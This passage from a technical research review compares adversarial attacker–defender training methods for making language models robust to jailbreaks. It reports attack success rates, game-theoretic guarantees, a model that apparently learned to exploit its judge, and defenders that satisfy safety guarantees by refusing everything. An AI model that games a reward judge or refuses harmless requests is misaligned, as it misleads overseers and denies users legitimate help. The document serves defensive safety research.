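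The swap violates the assumption that both models optimize the same loss. Suppose prompt A scores 0.50 for the attacker and has a defender loss of 0.3, while prompt B scores 0.49 and has a defender loss of 0.8. The attacker writes A because it scores higher. After a training step lowers A's score to 0.48, the attacker switches to B, and the defender's loss on the attack jumps to about 0.8. The worst-case loss was already at least that high, but the defender had not been trained on B. This jump cannot happen when both models use the same loss, because the two prompts then have equal losses when the attacker switches.

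Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) identify a related mismatch in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Developers of image classifiers want to reduce errors, but an error count gives no useful gradient, so the attacker and defender both use a surrogate, usually cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class). When suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it is a sound goal for the defender. But raising the bound does not necessarily raise the error, so an attacker that tries to raise it may be weak.

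For example, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 40% and two wrong classes 30% each. Another gives the correct class 45%, one wrong class 50% and the other 5%. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first, because its cross-entropy is higher (0.92 compared with 0.80), but only the second causes an error.

The proposed solution has the attacker maximize the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one, while the defender still minimizes the surrogate. If the correct class has a probability above 50% at the perturbation with the largest margin, no allowed perturbation causes an error. This guarantee holds only if the attacker finds the true maximum, and Danskin's theorem no longer gives the defender's gradient. For images, the old objective may reduce robustness only modestly in practice, since the new method was about as robust as standard adversarial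 training.

For language models, the judge's score is a proxy for actual harm. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each output separately instead of comparing pairs, rewards during training looked better, but attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They suspect the models had learned to exploit the judge. The evidence that zero-sum rewards are themselves a problem is weaker, since MAGIC greatly reduced attack success using rewards that are zero-sum apart from a formatting term.

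A developer could keep a separate reward for training the attacker, sample several of its prompts for each request, and train the defender on the one with the highest defender loss. However, the attacker might still never write the worst possible prompt.

### One model in both roles

Sharing parameters means that the attacker changes whenever the defender does. Let $\bar\ell(\theta,\phi)$ be the average loss of a defender with parameters $\theta$ on the prompts of an attacker with parameters $\phi$, and let $u=\nabla_\theta\bar\ell$ and $v=\nabla_\phi\bar\ell$. With separate models, a step of size $\eta$ moves the defender by $-\eta u$ and the attacker by $\eta v$. A shared model has $\phi=\theta$ and moves by $\eta(v-u)$. For a small step, the defender's loss on the attacker's current prompts changes by

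$$\eta\,(u^\top v-\|u\|^2),$$

and the attacker's success against the current defender changes by $\eta(\|v\|^2-u^\top v)$. If $u^\top v$ is positive, each role makes less progress than it would alone. If it is larger than $\|u\|^2$, the update makes the defender worse on the very prompts it is training on. If $u^\top v$ is negative, the roles help each other.

La Malfa and colleagues argue that when one model plays both attacker and defender, the main problem is conflict between the roles, which leaves the model mediocre at both. Paulus and colleagues object instead that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Using separate models solves both problems but takes more memory. ABS compromises by using adapters, the largest of which add only about 250 million parameters to a 14-billion-parameter model.

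ABS attackers were stronger than Self-RedTeam's in tests with 100 requests. Against the original 7B model, the ABS attacker succeeded 24% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attacker 9%. When each attacker faced the other method's 7B defender, the ABS attacker succeeded 18% of the time and the Self-RedTeam attacker 6%.

The benefits for the defender depended on model size. With 3 billion parameters, the ABS defender was much more robust than Self-RedTeam's, with attack success rates on DAN of 32.0% for ABS and 60.3% for Self-RedTeam. With 7 billion, the results were mixed, and with 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better on HarmBench (5.6% compared with 9.3%) and WildJailbreak (66.1% compared with 70.6%). Besides separating the attacker and defender roles, ABS differs from Self-RedTeam in training only small adapters rather than all the model's weights. At 3 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam's full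 training lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while ABS barely changed it. Training a single shared adapter of the same size would show how much of the difference comes from separating the roles.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The Self-RedTeam paper proves that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt has an expected reward of at least zero, which the paper defines as safe. The proof assumes that a refusal always earns zero, so the defender can guarantee itself zero by refusing. If any prompt gave it less, the attacker would switch to that prompt.

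La Malfa and colleagues point out that a defender that refuses everything can satisfy this guarantee. Suppose the attacker writes only malicious prompts, for which no safe answer earns more than zero. Refusing is then a best response, and the attacker cannot push the reward below zero by writing something else. An ideal defender that refuses malicious prompts and answers all others helpfully also earns zero against this attacker, so the game's outcome does not distinguish it from the defender that refuses everything.

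In practice, all five methods also train the defender on harmless requests. Under MAGIC's rewards, the defender gets 1.5 for refusing a harmful request or helpfully answering a harmless one, and 0.5 for refusing a harmless one. If half the requests are harmful, a defender that always refuses averages 1.0 and an ideal defender averages 1.5. But if the attacker could make harmful and harmless requests indistinguishable, always refusing would again score higher than always answering, which would average zero.

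Self-RedTeam's guarantee also covers only the average reward. On a prompt the attacker does not use, a defender could give a harmful answer 20% of the time, for a reward of −1, and a helpful answer the rest of the time, for a reward of 0.5. The average is 0.2, so the prompt counts as safe. Wen and colleagues get a stronger result from a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender responds optimally to every possible prompt. Every answer it might give is then safe according to the reward. However, this definition assumes good behaviour on prompts the attacker never writes, and the defender is not trained directly on those prompts.

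AdvGame's equilibrium relies on a similar idealization. With a KL penalty and a separate set of probabilities for every prompt, the defender has a unique best policy that does not depend on the attacker. The attacker matters in practice because a real defender learns from a limited sample of prompts and has to generalize to the rest.

### Attacker quality

To test whether the attacker needs to adapt, Paulus and colleagues trained a defender against a frozen attacker that had learned only to format its output correctly. Attacks on this defender succeeded 5.1% of the time on HarmBench, 16.6% on WildJailbreak and 15.0% on DAN, compared with 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3% for a defender trained against an adapting attacker. Adaptation helped, but on WildJailbreak, where attacks on the original model succeeded 69.6% of the time, training against the frozen attacker produced most of the improvement. Changing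 the judge or removing parameter averaging made a larger difference than freezing the attacker.

In MAGIC, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded less often against a defender trained with a frozen attacker (12.7%) than against one trained with the full method, in which the attacker adapts (19.8%). But the defender trained with the frozen attacker also answered fewer harmless requests on XSTest, a test of excessive refusal (81.2% compared with 94.5%), and was worse at following ordinary instructions. The adapting attacker may have improved the balance between safety and usefulness rather than safety alone.

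AdvGRPO compares defenders trained against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. With the larger attacker, the attack success rate against the trained defender was lower on HarmBench (4.7% instead of 8.1%) and WildJailbreak (21.2% instead of 31.7%), but only slightly lower on DAN (24.0% instead of 25.7%). Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender. However, the defender also answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (88.8% instead of 95.6%), so greater caution could explain part of the gain. They suspect that a narrow range of framings limited progress on DAN, and a larger attacker would not necessarily widen that range.

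A fairer test of attacker quality would compare defenders that answer the same share of harmless requests. It would also measure, during training, how far each attacker's attacks fall short of those found by a strong search, because a larger attacker does not always come closer to the worst case.

### Own attacker compared with independent search

Paulus et al. and Wen et al. also tested their defenders against search methods not used in training. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, for Qwen2.5-7B before and after joint training. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several branches of revisions, and AutoDAN-Turbo collects strategies as it runs.

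| Attack | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Own trained attacker | 55.6 → 11.3 | 58.0 → 9.0 |
| PAIR | 45.0 → 7.2 | 44.4 → 25.3 |
| TAP | 48.8 → 10.0 | 63.8 → 35.6 |
| GCG | 61.6 → 25.3 | 43.9 → 11.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | – | 75.0 → 54.7 |

AdvGame's trained attacker was about as strong as PAIR and TAP, the two searches that write readable text, although it had only ten attempts per request. GCG, whose prompts are mostly unreadable, succeeded more than twice as often, but Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited their defence to natural language. The attacker was therefore a reasonable stand-in for PAIR and TAP but missed weaknesses outside the kind of text it was trained to write.

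MAGIC's attacker had become poor at finding its defender's weaknesses. With one attempt per request, it succeeded on 9.0% of requests, slightly less than an untrained attacker (10.5%). Against the original model, it had been much stronger than the untrained attacker (58.0% compared with 37.3%), so the defender had evidently adapted specifically to it. The searches used different requests and more attempts, so the gap between 9.0% and 54.7% is not a clean measure of the attacker's shortfall. GCG must also have been far from the worst case, because it did worse than sending the harmful requests unchanged, which succeeded 13.4% of the time.

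The trained defender has lower loss on the tested attacks, but this does not prove that its worst-case loss is lower, because each attack gives only a lower bound. A proof would require an upper bound for the trained defender that is below a lower bound for the original one, and none of the five methods provides an upper bound. Still, attacks succeeded less often under every search in the table, which is much stronger evidence of general improvement than a drop against the training attacker alone.

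The improvement was smaller for some other kinds of attack. AdvGame's Llama 3.1 8B defender reduced its own attacker's success rate to 9.7%, but fixed, human-written DAN prompts still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3% before training. MAGIC's defender trained on single prompts. When Wen and colleagues tested it with multi-turn conversations, at least one of ten strategies worked for 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.
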